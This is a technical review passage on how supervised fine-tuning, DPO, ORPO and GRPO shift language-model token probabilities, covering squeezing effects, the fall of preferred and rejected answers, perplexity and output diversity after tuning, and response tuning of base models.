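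Shuffled text is close to this extreme, because almost every word is an unlikely continuation of the one before it. An ordinary sentence contains many tokens that SFT may favour, so its probability falls less. Small losses to competing tokens at every position are therefore enough to explain the steady fall in the probability of shuffled text, without any pressure against nonsense in particular.

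The fall of the model's own earlier answers is weaker evidence still. If a researcher draws answers from the original model at its actual probabilities, their average log-probability can't rise under any later training. In expectation, the change is

average change = −KL(p₀ ‖ p₁)

where p₀ and p₁ are the model's probabilities before and after tuning, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. An average fall in a fair sample of old answers proves that the model has changed, but not that training suppressed them.

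The rule doesn't apply to the maths solutions that Pang and colleagues scored. They sampled the solutions at a temperature of 0.8, which favours likely tokens, and paired correct and wrong ones in equal numbers. Both groups could therefore become more likely on average.

### What fixed answers leave out

The probability of a class of answers, such as refusals, is the sum of the probabilities of every answer in it, and a fixed list of tracked answers includes only a few of them. Suppose a model can refuse a request with two different wordings. Tuning lowers the probability of the first from 0.10 to 0.01 and raises that of the second from 0.05 to 0.30. A researcher who tracks only the first wording sees a tenfold drop, even though the total probability of a refusal has risen from 0.15 to 0.31.

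Averaging log-probabilities can mislead a researcher even when they track more answers. If one harmful answer rises from 0.1 to 0.2 while another falls from one in a million to one in a billion, the average log-probability drops by about 3.1, so harmful answers appear much rarer. But their combined probability has doubled, because almost all of it belongs to the first answer.

In the maths experiment, accuracy on test problems rose from 55.6% to 65.2% even though the recorded wrong solutions became more likely. It would be the opposite error to infer from the rise in those particular solutions that the model gave wrong answers more often. Pang and colleagues measured accuracy by letting the model pick its most likely token at each step, so accuracy doesn't measure the total probability of a wrong solution either.

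Multiple-choice questions avoid part of this difficulty. A researcher can rescale the probabilities of the listed options to add up to one, calculate f₀ and f₁ for each question, and compare each wrong option's change with a proportional fall. The result applies only to the choice among those options. The data Hamdan and Yuret used would allow this calculation, but their published curves show average log-probabilities per character, and the shares for individual questions can't be recovered from those averages.

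## What changes when training names answers to avoid

SFT never marks an answer as bad, so an answer's probability falls only as a side effect of raising others. Some objectives add a term that directly lowers the probability of particular tokens or answers. These outputs usually become less likely, but so do many that the term doesn't target, sometimes including the answers people preferred.

### Three penalties

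The simplest is the unlikelihood penalty, which Welleck and colleagues introduced in 2019. Hong and colleagues describe its use against repetition, where the tokens to avoid are those that have just appeared in the text. For each unwanted token c, the loss gains a term

−log(1 − p(c))

The penalty on an unwanted token c, −log(1 − p(c)), is close to zero when c is rare and grows without limit as p(c) approaches 1. Its gradient pushes down log p(c) with a strength of p(c) / (1 − p(c)). This strength is 1.5 for a token with probability 0.60 but only about 0.01 for a token with probability 0.01, so the push almost stops once the token is rare.

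ORPO, the method that Hong and colleagues propose, applies a penalty to a complete rejected answer while SFT continues on the chosen one:

L = L(SFT) − λ × log σ(log[odds(chosen) / odds(rejected)])

The odds of an answer are P / (1 − P), where P is the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty pushes the rejected answer down less as the chosen answer's odds rise relative to the rejected answer's. Hong and colleagues preferred odds to a plain ratio of probabilities because they expected the latter to push disfavoured tokens down too far in a model that is still learning the style of the data.

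When they repeated their pilot with λ set to 1, the rejected answers became less likely instead of more likely, while the likelihood of the chosen ones rose about as much as under SFT alone. They used a λ of only 0.1 to 0.25 for their larger models, where the likelihood of the rejected answers may have fallen less.

DPO compares the model with a frozen copy from before preference tuning, called the reference model:

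L = −log σ(β × [log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))])

The expression in square brackets is the margin, the amount by which the gap between the two log-probabilities has widened since training began. The gradient pushes the chosen answer up and the rejected answer down, both with a strength of β × σ(−β × margin). This strength doesn't depend on how rare the rejected answer already is, so one that starts with a log-probability of −200 gets the same initial push as one that starts at −20. The push also fades slowly. If β is 0.1, a common setting, the push still has 38% of its initial strength when the margin reaches 14.45, where the ratio between the two probabilities has grown almost two-million-fold.

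### The squeezing effect

Training can make a token less likely by moving up the cross-entropy gradient instead of down. A step of size η lowers the token's logit by η × (1 − p), where p is the token's probability, and raises every other logit by η times that token's own probability, so the most likely of the other tokens get the largest boost. The table applies one step of size 1 to the four probabilities from the earlier SFT example.

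| Token | Before | After pushing down the rare token | After pushing down the most likely token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.60 | 0.683 | 0.439 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.253 | 0.442 |
| Third | 0.09 | 0.062 | 0.108 |
| Rare | 0.01 | 0.0023 | 0.0110 |

Pushing down the rare token frees less than 0.008 of probability, yet the most likely token gains 0.083. About nine-tenths of this gain comes from the second and third tokens. Both lost probability even though their logits rose by 0.30 and 0.09, because the top token's logit rose by 0.60 and probabilities depend on the differences between logits. The third token counts as suppressed because it fell below 0.071, where a proportional fall would have left it. Pushing down the most likely token instead frees 0.16 of probability, and all the other tokens gain.

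Ren and Sutherland describe a "squeezing effect" that occurs when training pushes down the probability of a named token. For a single prediction in a simple classifier, they prove that the named token always becomes less likely and that the most likely of the other tokens always becomes more likely. The remaining tokens all gain probability if the distribution is flat, but they tend to lose it if one token dominates, especially when the named token is already rare. In a simulation with 50 classes, pushing down a class with a probability of about one in 100,000 also lowered the probabilities of three classes that had been fairly likely.

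Both conditions are common in DPO. A language model usually concentrates its probability on a few tokens, and the rejected answers often come from people or other models, so the model being tuned may give them low probability. The unlikelihood penalty would barely produce the effect, because its push on a token with probability 0.01 is about a hundredth as strong as the push in the table.

DPO also pushes the chosen answer up, which prevents squeezing at the first token where the two answers differ. Both answers have the same preceding text there, so the softmax denominators cancel, and if the logits moved independently, the chosen token would have to become more likely. But later tokens of the rejected answer follow different text, where nothing offsets the downward push, so squeezing can occur. Shared parameters can then spread its effects to other answers.

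### What happened to the tracked answers

Ren and Sutherland repeated their tracking experiment with DPO. The probability of the chosen answers rose slightly at first and then fell, while that of the rejected answers fell faster. The other tracked answers, including rewordings, replies to other questions and unrelated sentences, also became less likely.

To find the missing probability, the team summed the log-probabilities of the most likely token at each position in the chosen answer. The total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data, a bigger gain than SFT had given the chosen answers themselves. For an answer of 100 tokens, this would raise the top token's typical probability from 0.32 to 0.53.

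These tokens don't form an answer that the model would write, because each prediction follows the text of the chosen answer, not the previous top token. The rise shows that predictions became more concentrated, not that one complete answer came to dominate. It fits a known fault of such models, which sometimes repeat the same phrase over and over.

The declines were faster when SFT had run longer before DPO. This also fits the explanation, since long SFT concentrates the model's predictions and makes the rejected answers less likely.

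Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, tested the explanation by weakening the downward push only when the rejected answer is already unlikely. Their main version, Gate-DPO, starts weakening the push when the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities falls to around 0.10. They also tested IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin instead of an ever wider one. The table gives changes in log-probability for Pythia-410M on the Anthropic-HH conversations, with the rejected column calculated from the margin and the chosen column.

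| Training | Margin | Chosen | Rejected | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | +14.45 | −11.90 | −26.35 | −27.55 |
| DPO after SFT on both answers | +8.86 | −12.20 | −21.06 | −20.27 |
| IPO | +8.48 | −0.95 | −9.43 | −7.82 |
| Gate-DPO | +8.48 | +1.17 | −7.31 | −1.42 |

With Gate-DPO, the unrelated answers lost only about a twentieth as much log-probability as with ordinary DPO, so most of their fall seems to have come from pushing down answers that were already unlikely. The rise in the chosen answers' log-probability is harder to attribute, because gating also keeps the margin smaller, which keeps the upward push on the chosen answer stronger for longer.

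Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, applied a similar correction to Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a much larger model that handles images and text. The corrected model scored 74.6% on a broad test of visual reasoning, compared with 71.1% after ordinary DPO. The researchers also changed the SFT stage, so the correction may not account for the whole gain.

### Making rejected answers likelier first

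If squeezing is worst when the rejected answer is unlikely, making that answer more likely before pushing it down should help. Ren and Sutherland did this by running SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers, followed by ordinary DPO. The probabilities of the other tracked answers then fell more slowly, and those of the top tokens rose less.

The quality test used Qwen1.5-1.8B and 1,000 test questions from Anthropic-HH. Two language models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, judged the answers against those of a model trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the chosen answers only.

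| Passes of DPO | Win rate, judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo | Win rate, judged by Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Training on the rejected answers made the model slightly worse before DPO but better after it. The size of the benefit is uncertain because the judges disagreed so much. With about 1,000 comparisons, the 51.5% win rate from Claude's judgments is not distinguishable from an even split. The team also excluded answers that degenerated into repetition. The new method produced fewer of these, so including them would probably have increased its lead.

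In Mouiche and Bahi's experiment, the same remedy reduced the fall in unrelated answers from 27.55 to 20.27 but did not help the chosen ones, which fell by 12.20 instead of 11.90. The remedy is also suited to datasets like these, where the rejected answers are reasonably good. A developer using it to suppress dangerous instructions would first have to teach the model to write them.

### Why preferred answers can fall

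In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found that preferred answers can lose probability even when each answer is a single token and the model trains on a single prompt. They asked models to agree or disagree with a statement in one word. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" became much more likely.

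Squeezing at later tokens can't explain this, since there are no later tokens. If the logits moved independently, "No" would have gained probability. The cause must be the parameters that the tokens share. A model computes each token's logit by multiplying its internal state at that position by the token's vector, and DPO moves the internal state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector.

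Suppose these vectors had only one dimension, from disagreement to agreement, with "Never" at −1.5, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1. "No" minus "Never" is +0.5, so training moves the internal state towards agreement. With a step size of 1, the state moves by +0.5, which changes the logits of "Never", "No" and "Yes" by −0.75, −0.5 and +0.5. "No" gains on "Never", as the loss requires, but "Yes" gains on both. In a real model, training also changes the token vectors, which helps the chosen token, but not enough in these experiments.

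A fall in the preferred answer's probability is sometimes harmless. When Llama-3-8B learned to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that became more likely included other spellings of "yes".

For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derived a score for how similar the model's internal states are for the two answers in a pair. They trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores. The preferred answers lost a lot of probability when the two answers scored as very similar, and gained some when they scored as very different. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other didn't predict which pairs would cause this loss.

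This matters for safety training, where both the preferred and rejected answers may be refusals. The team sampled two answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each unsafe prompt and labelled refusals as preferable. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals. DPO on these pairs reduced the refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%, even though the training was meant only to teach refusal. Adding an SFT term prevented the drop, and training on only the 5% of pairs whose answers were least similar raised the refusal rate further.

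*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) summarises an argument that the chosen answers must become less likely, based on the same identity that makes a model's own earlier answers less likely on average. But the identity doesn't apply to the chosen answers, because they aren't a fair sample of the model's own, and for the least similar pairs they did become more likely. The argument is stronger after long SFT on the chosen answers, which makes the reference model's own output resemble them.

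A model can still get worse at other tasks when training protects the chosen answers. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studied DPO with an added SFT term, using a reward that measures how much each answer's probability changed relative to the reference model. The chosen answers' reward stayed within 0.08 of zero while the rejected answers' reward fell to −14.2, yet the model still did worse on some tasks outside the training target.

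### The same effect in reinforcement learning

In GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method for language models, the model writes several answers to each question. Training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Because the model wrote the unwanted answers itself, they tend to be more likely than rejected answers from elsewhere, so squeezing should be weaker.

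Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPS*, argue that GRPO still limits the variety of solutions a model can find. They counted how many maths competition problems each model solved at least once in 128 attempts. After GRPO training on 3,000 questions, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did worse on four of five tests. On one of those four, it solved 7 of 30 problems, down from 12. The 7-billion-parameter version improved on all five tests. Huo and colleagues suggest that the smaller model's predictions were more concentrated before training.

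The SPS method alternates GRPO with brief training on the model's own answers, especially the less likely ones. With SPS, the smaller model did at least as well as with GRPO on all five tests. Results for the larger model were mixed, and after training on 5,000 questions it did worse with SPS than with GRPO on three tests.

The evidence that squeezing causes the loss of variety is weak. GRPO raised the average log-probability of the model's greedy answers, produced by always choosing the most likely token, from −124.3 to −122.4 on one test and from −120.7 to −115.0 on another. Both shifts are small, and on the second test the value for SPS matches GRPO's to seven decimal places, so it can't show that SPS reduced the concentration. The paper's proof of the squeezing effect also has a sign error. Lowering one logit and leaving the others unchanged makes every other token more likely, but the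 proof concludes that nearly all of them become less likely. The effect requires the other logits to rise by unequal amounts, as they do in Ren and Sutherland's proof.

### How far suppression spreads

DPO lowers the probability of a rejected answer faster than that of its rewordings, and lowers the probability of those rewordings faster than that of rewordings of the chosen answer. If a harmful answer can take thousands of forms, training against one of them therefore also suppresses similar forms, but many of them less strongly.

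Training can lower unrelated answers as much as the answers it names to avoid. In Mouiche and Bahi's run with ordinary DPO, the rejected answers fell by 26.35 and the unrelated ones by 27.55, so the rejected answers were not suppressed relative to the unrelated ones. Small losses at every token add up, so this comparison may exaggerate the pressure on unrelated text. With Gate-DPO, the rejected answers fell less than with ordinary DPO, but they fell by 5.89 more than the unrelated ones, so the suppression was better targeted.

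Developers often judge preference tuning by the margin, but it is a poor measure of how rare the rejected answer has become. In the table above, IPO, Gate-DPO and DPO after SFT on both answers all had margins between 8.48 and 8.86, while the rejected answers fell by between 7.31 and 21.06. DPO after SFT started from a model that had just been trained on the rejected answers, so its larger fall doesn't necessarily mean that they ended up rarer.

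A rejected answer can become more likely while the margin between it and the chosen answer widens. Suppose the chosen answer's probability rises from 0.05 to 0.60 and the rejected answer's from 0.04 to 0.10. The chosen answer goes from 1.25 times as likely as the rejected one to 6 times as likely, so the DPO loss improves, but the model produces the rejected answer two and a half times as often as before. To find out whether an unwanted answer has become rare, a researcher has to measure the probability of that answer and its other wordings.

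## Comparing base and tuned models on raw text and variety of output

Developers often publish a base model and a tuned version of it. The two usually share a vocabulary, so a researcher can give both the same text and compare the probabilities they assign to each token. Unlike Ren and Sutherland's tracking method, this comparison doesn't require access to the training run. It also works for text that few tuning sets include, such as encyclopedia entries and news reports.

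Studies usually summarise the result as perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−[log p(token 1) + … + log p(token N)] / N)

A perplexity of 10 means that the model gave the tokens of the text a geometric mean probability of one in ten. Dividing the base model's perplexity by the tuned model's gives the factor by which fine-tuning multiplied that mean.

### Ordinary documents after tuning

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) found that models tuned by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) consistently predicted text worse than their base models. In RLHF, a model learns from scores that reflect people's preferences. The base models were Llama 2 and OLMo, and the tuned versions were Llama 2 Chat, Tulu 2 and an RLHF version of OLMo. The test text came from nine collections, including Wikipedia, a large web crawl, scientific papers, recent BBC news, instructions and chat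 conversations.

The table shows perplexity per word from *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) on about 80 million words from Dolma, an open collection of web pages, code, books and papers. The tuned models are Llama 2 Chat and a version of OLMo 2 after DPO.

| Family | Base, 7 billion parameters | Tuned, 7 billion | Base, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 9.86 | 13.91 | 8.77 |
| OLMo 2 | 9.80 | 12.76 | 8.76 |

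Tuning raised perplexity about three to four times as much as switching from the 13-billion-parameter base model to the 7-billion-parameter one did. It lowered the typical probability of a word to 71% of its base-model value in Llama 2 and to 77% in OLMo 2. At the Llama 2 rate, a 100-word passage becomes almost 10¹⁵ times less likely.

The same loss looks smaller when expressed as the size of a compressed file. Yuan, Shao and Li (2025) explain in *Information Capacity* that a compressor using a model's predictions needs about −log₂ p bits for a token of probability p. With Llama 2, it would need 3.30 bits per word of this text before tuning and 3.80 after, or 15% more.

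Competition could explain losses of this size. If the favoured tokens' total probability rose from 0.50 to 0.65 at every position, and the other tokens all fell in proportion, each would keep 70% of its old probability, which is about the average for Llama 2. But that average includes words that gained probability, so we can't tell from it whether the words that lost probability all fell by the same factor.

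Tjuatja and Neubig grouped words with similar meanings and contexts to find differences that the average doesn't show. They kept a group if its median probability differed between the two models by more than 0.1, or if its median log-probability differed by more than 1, since the second threshold can also pick up rare words. The tuned models did worse overall but better in some contexts involving dialogue and conversation.

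Li and colleagues found that tuned models also had higher perplexity than base models on the chat and instruction collections, even though these resemble what the tuned models write. When continuing their own text, the tuned models gave the most likely next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well below 0.7 for the base models. Tuning seems to have moved probability towards the model's own phrasing and away from other text, including both encyclopedia entries and other people's chat replies. This suggests that documents lost probability because the model's own phrasing gained it, rather than because tuning worked against documents in particular.

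The team then trained both versions of each model further on text from each collection, and the tuned versions still did worse. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the lost skill is at least not trivial to recover. However, the base models received the same extra training, so the tuned models may have regained the base models' original level while still falling short of their new one.

A tuned model could also score badly just because it is too confident, even if it ranks the possible next tokens correctly. To test this, Li and colleagues used LAMBADA, a set of story passages in which a model has to supply the last word, and counted how many wrong tokens each model ranked above the right one.

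| Llama 2 model | Average wrong guesses | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, base | 7.62 | 68.4% |
| 7 billion, tuned | 9.99 | 56.7% |
| 70 billion, base | 6.18 | 67.6% |
| 70 billion, tuned | 8.64 | 66.5% |

The order of the tokens did change, so overconfidence isn't the whole explanation. In the larger model, exact matches barely fell, so the extra wrong guesses probably came mostly on words that it already predicted poorly. Even these results don't require suppression, because if all the tokens that lose probability shrink by the same factor, they keep their order, but boosted tokens can still overtake the right one. Two or three such tokens per passage would explain the averages.

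All these tests give the model the real document up to each token it has to predict. After half an encyclopedia article, more of the article is the obvious continuation, so the tests measure how well a model continues off-format text, not how often it would start writing such text in reply to a user. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) reports that base models tend to respond to a user's question by repeating it, adding questions of their own, supplying related context or answering in a way people don't like. The first few tokens largely determine which of these happens, and tuning may lower the probability of an off-format opening far more than an average over whole documents suggests.

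### Forgetting across many tasks

A published pair of base and tuned models shows only one tuning run. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Demystifying Language Model Forgetting with Low-rank Example Associations*, tuned many copies of the same model, each on a different task, and measured how much the log-perplexity of documents from its earlier training rose. Log-perplexity is the average of −log p over the tokens, so a rise of 0.1 means the typical token lost about 10% of its probability.

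For OLMo-7B, the team used 85 tasks and 141,876 documents from Dolma, which gives a table with 85 rows and 141,876 columns. They then looked for a simpler description of the table. The simplest one they tried has a single number for each task and a single number for each document:

forgetting of document j after task i ≈ a(i) × b(j)

Here a(i) is how much damage task i does, and b(j) is how vulnerable document j is. Suppose two tasks have damage values of 1 and 3, and two documents have vulnerabilities of 0.02 and 0.05. The documents' log-perplexity then rises by 0.02 and 0.05 after the milder task, and by 0.06 and 0.15 after the harsher one. The same documents have the largest increases whichever task the model has learned.

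This description, a rank-one approximation, accounted for more than half of the variation in forgetting. Adding two more products of the same form (rank three) raised the share to at least 69% in the OLMo models. In a comparison across 19 tasks, the rank-three version explained more than 88% of the variation in the older Pythia and MPT models, but only about 75% in OLMo-7B and 65% in the newer OLMo 2. Forgetting in more capable models seems to depend more on the particular combination of task and document.

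In OLMo-1B, Jin and Ren found that similarity between a tuning task and a document barely predicted forgetting. They tried four measures of similarity, including shared wording and gradient similarity, and none had a correlation with forgetting larger than 0.1. Similarity should have been a better predictor if tuning mainly lowered the probability of text that resembled or conflicted with the new examples. The result is surprising given Ren and Sutherland's formula, but similarity can raise an output's probability as well as lower it, so the effects may cancel over a complete run.

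The low-rank pattern fits general competition better than suppression of particular content, since much of the loss depends on how strongly the model was disturbed and little on what the new task was about. Still, documents lost at different rates, and some of the differences depended on the task. For example, Stack Overflow pages lost less when OLMo-7B was trained to summarise and more when it was trained on certain kinds of paraphrasing. Even a purely proportional fall at every token would produce differences between documents, because the favoured tokens take more probability in some contexts than in others. Separating these explanations would require the probabilities of the competing tokens at each position, which log-perplexity leaves out.

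Jin and Ren measured how much a model forgot of just 30 documents after tuning on a new task, and from this they could estimate which other documents it would forget most. Mixing more of those documents into the tuning data reduced forgetting more than mixing in random ones.

### Which token choices change

Perplexity tests use text that someone else wrote. Lin and colleagues instead examined the answers that tuned models give. They collected a tuned model's answers to 1,000 queries, taking its most likely token each time. At every position, they gave the base model the query and the answer so far, then checked where the tuned model's token stood in the base model's ranking. A position is

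- unshifted if the base model also ranks that token first;
- marginal if the base model ranks it second or third;
- shifted if the base model ranks it lower.

For Llama-2-7b and its chat version, 77.7% of positions were unshifted and another 14.5% were marginal. Most of the shifted tokens were stylistic, such as "Thank", "However" and "Here", or belonged to warnings and refusals, such as "sorry" and "cannot". Words that carried facts were mostly unshifted. Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in two models tuned by SFT alone, Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct. They report that 5% to 7% of positions were shifted across the three pairs, though their averages for the Llama pair imply 7.8%.

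The two models differed less as the answers went on. Soon after the fifth token, the tuned model's chosen token had an average rank below 5 among the base model's predictions, and near the end of an answer the base model often gave it a probability close to 1.

These percentages make the two models look more alike than they would be in use. The base model always receives the tuned model's earlier words, so a disagreement at one position doesn't carry over to the next. A 100-token answer with 7.8% of its positions shifted contains about eight shifted tokens. If the base model gave each of them a probability of 0.05, it would choose all eight about once in 26 billion attempts.

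A position can also count as unshifted despite a large change in probabilities. If the top token stays the same and its probability rises from 0.40 to 0.99, the total probability of all the alternatives falls by a factor of 60. The classes describe only the tuned model's top token, so they don't measure how much less likely the other tokens became.

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitation Game*, used the same classes to compare SFT with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. They trained models on reasoning problems derived from programming contests and tested them on reasoning and maths.

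| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b to Llama 2 Chat | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| SFT on reasoning problems | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO on reasoning problems | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

The SFT figures resemble the older ones, but the starting points differ. Zhang and colleagues include DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, which was already tuned, among their base models. Their figures therefore measure how far another round of training moved a model, which is not always its distance from a true base model.

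After SFT, the shifted tokens included "requested", "allowed" and "grid", which reflect the wording of the training problems. The few tokens that shifted after GRPO had more to do with calculation, such as "count", "sum" and "operation".

*Sparse but Critical* (2026) reports a similar contrast on competition maths. SFT changed predictions at more positions and raised tokens from lower in the original ranking. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers mostly reordered tokens that were already near the top.

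This gap is to be expected, because in GRPO the model writes its own training answers, so training can reward only tokens that were already likely enough to appear, while SFT can teach it answers it would almost never have written. But Zhang and colleagues' study also used different amounts of data, about 114,000 examples for SFT and 10,000 problems for GRPO, so the method may not explain the whole gap.

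### How many continuations remain

Variety concerns how many different continuations a model would produce. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measure it with the branching factor:

B = exp(H / N)

H is the entropy of the complete answer, which is the average of −log p over the answers the model would give, and N is the answer's length in tokens. The branching factor is 4 for a model that always chooses among four equally likely tokens, and 1 for a model that is always certain. With two possible tokens of probability 0.955 and 0.045, it is about 1.2.

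Yang and colleagues estimated the branching factor of Llama 2 and Llama 3 models from 50 sampled answers to each prompt. The tasks included exam questions, news, stories and continuations of random strings. Overall, the base models' branching factor was two to five times that of the tuned models. At the start of an answer, it was about 12 in base models and about 1.2 in strongly tuned ones.

At the start of a response, a base model might begin another question or a forum post instead of an answer, so this fall in the branching factor includes the loss of off-format openings. Competition between openings is enough to explain the fall. If a dozen openings were equally likely and tuning raised the probability of one to 0.97, the branching factor would drop to roughly 1.2 even if the other eleven all shrank by the same factor of about 30.

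Some narrowing happens without tuning. The branching factor tended to fall as base models wrote more, even after a prompt of random characters. When the team replaced the earlier text with random tokens, the branching factor jumped and then usually fell again in both base and tuned models. Tuning lowered the overall level and made the early fall steeper. A base model's output also narrows when it follows a few words in the style of an assistant.

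Li and colleagues found the same loss of variety when they measured repeated phrases. For each of 80 prompts, they sampled 100 answers from Llama 2 models. In the tuned models, the most common ten-token phrase for a prompt appeared in 60% of the answers on average. The tuned models repeated phrases more than the base models even after the team adjusted the sampling so that both produced a similar overall mix of short phrases. In effect, the tuned models reused the same passages in the same order and varied the wording between them.

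### Which training stage narrows the output

Most published assistants have gone through SFT and at least one further training stage. A comparison of Llama 2 with Llama 2 Chat, for instance, measures the combined effect of SFT and RLHF, so it can't show how much SFT alone contributed. Some developers also publish models from intermediate stages, which makes it possible to partly separate the effects of each stage.

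Yang and colleagues used such models to measure the branching factor in story writing. In OLMo 2 with 7 billion parameters, SFT reduced it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion version, DPO had the larger effect, reducing it by 25.6% compared with 14.9% for SFT. In another series of models, SFT lowered it from 4.05 to 2.35, and DPO then lowered it only to 2.17.

Other measures also show that SFT is one of several causes of reduced variety. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested whether models could choose among options at requested rates. It measured error by total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to match the request. In the OLMo 2 series, the error was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. The tuned version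 of Mistral-7B, which its developers describe as trained by SFT without RLHF, had an error 0.26 higher than its base model's. The base models weren't reliable either, so tuning made an existing weakness worse.

*I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) scored how surprising each new answer was, given earlier answers to the same prompt. This score also fell at every stage of OLMo-2-7B.

Which post-training stage reduces diversity most depends on the training data as well as the method. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) studied two lines of models that went through the same three stages, one trained to reason at length and the other to follow instructions. Averaged over 15 tasks, SFT removed 62% of the base model's diversity in the reasoning line and 38% in the instruction line. DPO removed much more in the instruction line than in the reasoning line. The paper attributes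 the difference to the reasoning line's SFT answers, which came from only two teacher models and were therefore unusually alike. DPO and reinforcement learning restored a little diversity on some tasks.

In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) studied how SFT changes the options a model favours. They used 15 tasks that ask for a random choice, such as a die roll or a digit, and began each answer with one of 100 phrases. The base models' favourite options depended heavily on the phrase. In one illustration, one phrase led mostly to 7 and another to 1. After SFT, all the phrases produced almost the same distribution, which closely matched the base model's distribution for one of the phrases. Later training stages mostly concentrated probability further on the most likely options in that distribution.

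Samanta and colleagues picked the matching phrase from 100 candidates after seeing the SFT results, so some resemblance is likely by chance. The nearly complete loss of sensitivity to phrasing is still striking. An option that was common after some phrases can become rare after all of them, even if nothing in the training counted against it.

### The blind spot for rare outputs

These measures of variety, and the comparisons of top-ranked tokens, reveal little about outputs that were already rare. When Yang and colleagues sampled answers, they kept only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities added up to at least 0.9. At every step, this discards the least likely tokens, which together hold up to 10% of the probability. Discarding them makes base models more coherent, but a harmful completion may lie entirely among the discarded tokens.

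Suppose a base model gives a probability of 0.50 to a favoured token, 0.49 to a harmless alternative and 0.01 to the start of a harmful answer. Tuning raises the favoured token to 0.95. If the other two fell proportionally, the harmful token would end up at 0.001. Suppose one tuned model gives it that probability and another gives it one in a million. Tuning has suppressed the harmful token only in the second model. But in both, the favoured token alone passes the 0.9 threshold, so the sampling rule discards every other token and the branching factor at this step is exactly 1. Both models also rank the same token first, so Lin and colleagues' classes don't distinguish them either.

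Removing the threshold would hardly help, because entropy weights every output by its probability. Without a cutoff, the two models would have branching factors of about 1.226 and 1.220. Yang and colleagues give a similar example, in which a token with probability 0.01 leads to a completely different answer but the branching factor stays close to 1. Total variation distance has the same weakness, because removing an option with probability 0.001 changes it by at most 0.001. Samanta and colleagues' measure of how concentrated probability is on the peaks also excludes the least likely options, with a cutoff at 0.9.

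Exam results give a rough idea of how much probability remains in the tail. Llama-3-70B answered 72.0% of a set of science and maths questions correctly with the 0.9 threshold and 63.5% without it. The tuned version's score fell only from 77.5% to 75.9% without the threshold. Unlikely tokens therefore lowered the tuned model's score less, which suggests that their total probability had shrunk. The scores don't show which tokens lost the most probability.

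To look further into the tail, Li and colleagues counted the tokens with a probability above one in 100 million. Tuned models had far fewer such tokens than base models when continuing their own text, but slightly more when reading text written by people. So the loss of rare tokens depended on the context. The smaller count in the models' own text doesn't prove suppression, because tokens can also drop below a fixed threshold when their probabilities all shrink by the same proportion.

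*Rebellious Student* (2026), a study of reasoning models, looks at positions where training substantially changed the predictions and checks how unlikely the new top token was under the original model. This can show that training raised a previously unlikely token, but not that it pushed another one down.

Scoring fixed text doesn't have this limitation. If the model gives a token in a passage a probability of one in a million, that token still contributes −13.8 to the passage's log-probability. The method could therefore test whether fine-tuning suppresses toxic text, by comparing the loss on toxic text with the loss on harmless alternatives after the same prompts. An average loss over Wikipedia, news and code can't show this, because toxic passages make up too little of the text to affect it.

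## Small changes that make a base model answer like an assistant

A base model often responds to a question with more questions, even though, given the earlier tokens of a tuned model's answer, it would usually pick the same next token. Several studies have looked for the smallest change that makes a base model answer like an assistant. Some of these changes don't alter the network's weights, so they can't have erased anything the base model could write.

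### Training on answers without their questions

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained two base models on the answers, but not the instructions, from LIMA, a set of 1,030 carefully chosen examples. This method, response tuning, shows a model what answers look like but not which answer belongs to which instruction. A language model then compared each response-tuned model's answers with those from the same base model after ordinary SFT on the complete LIMA pairs. A win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. The table also includes models that Hewitt and colleagues tuned on instructions and answers from a single kind of task.

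| Training | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA answers only | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| School maths | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poetry | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Python code | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The team tested two simple explanations for the success of response tuning. The first was that the words "user" and "assistant", which mark turns in the training format, might indicate to a model what to do. But Llama-2-7B still had a win rate of 41.8% when the letters A and B replaced those words. The second was that some answers begin by restating the question. After the team rewrote the 99 answers that seemed to do so, OLMo-7B had a win rate of 43.3%, almost the same as before.

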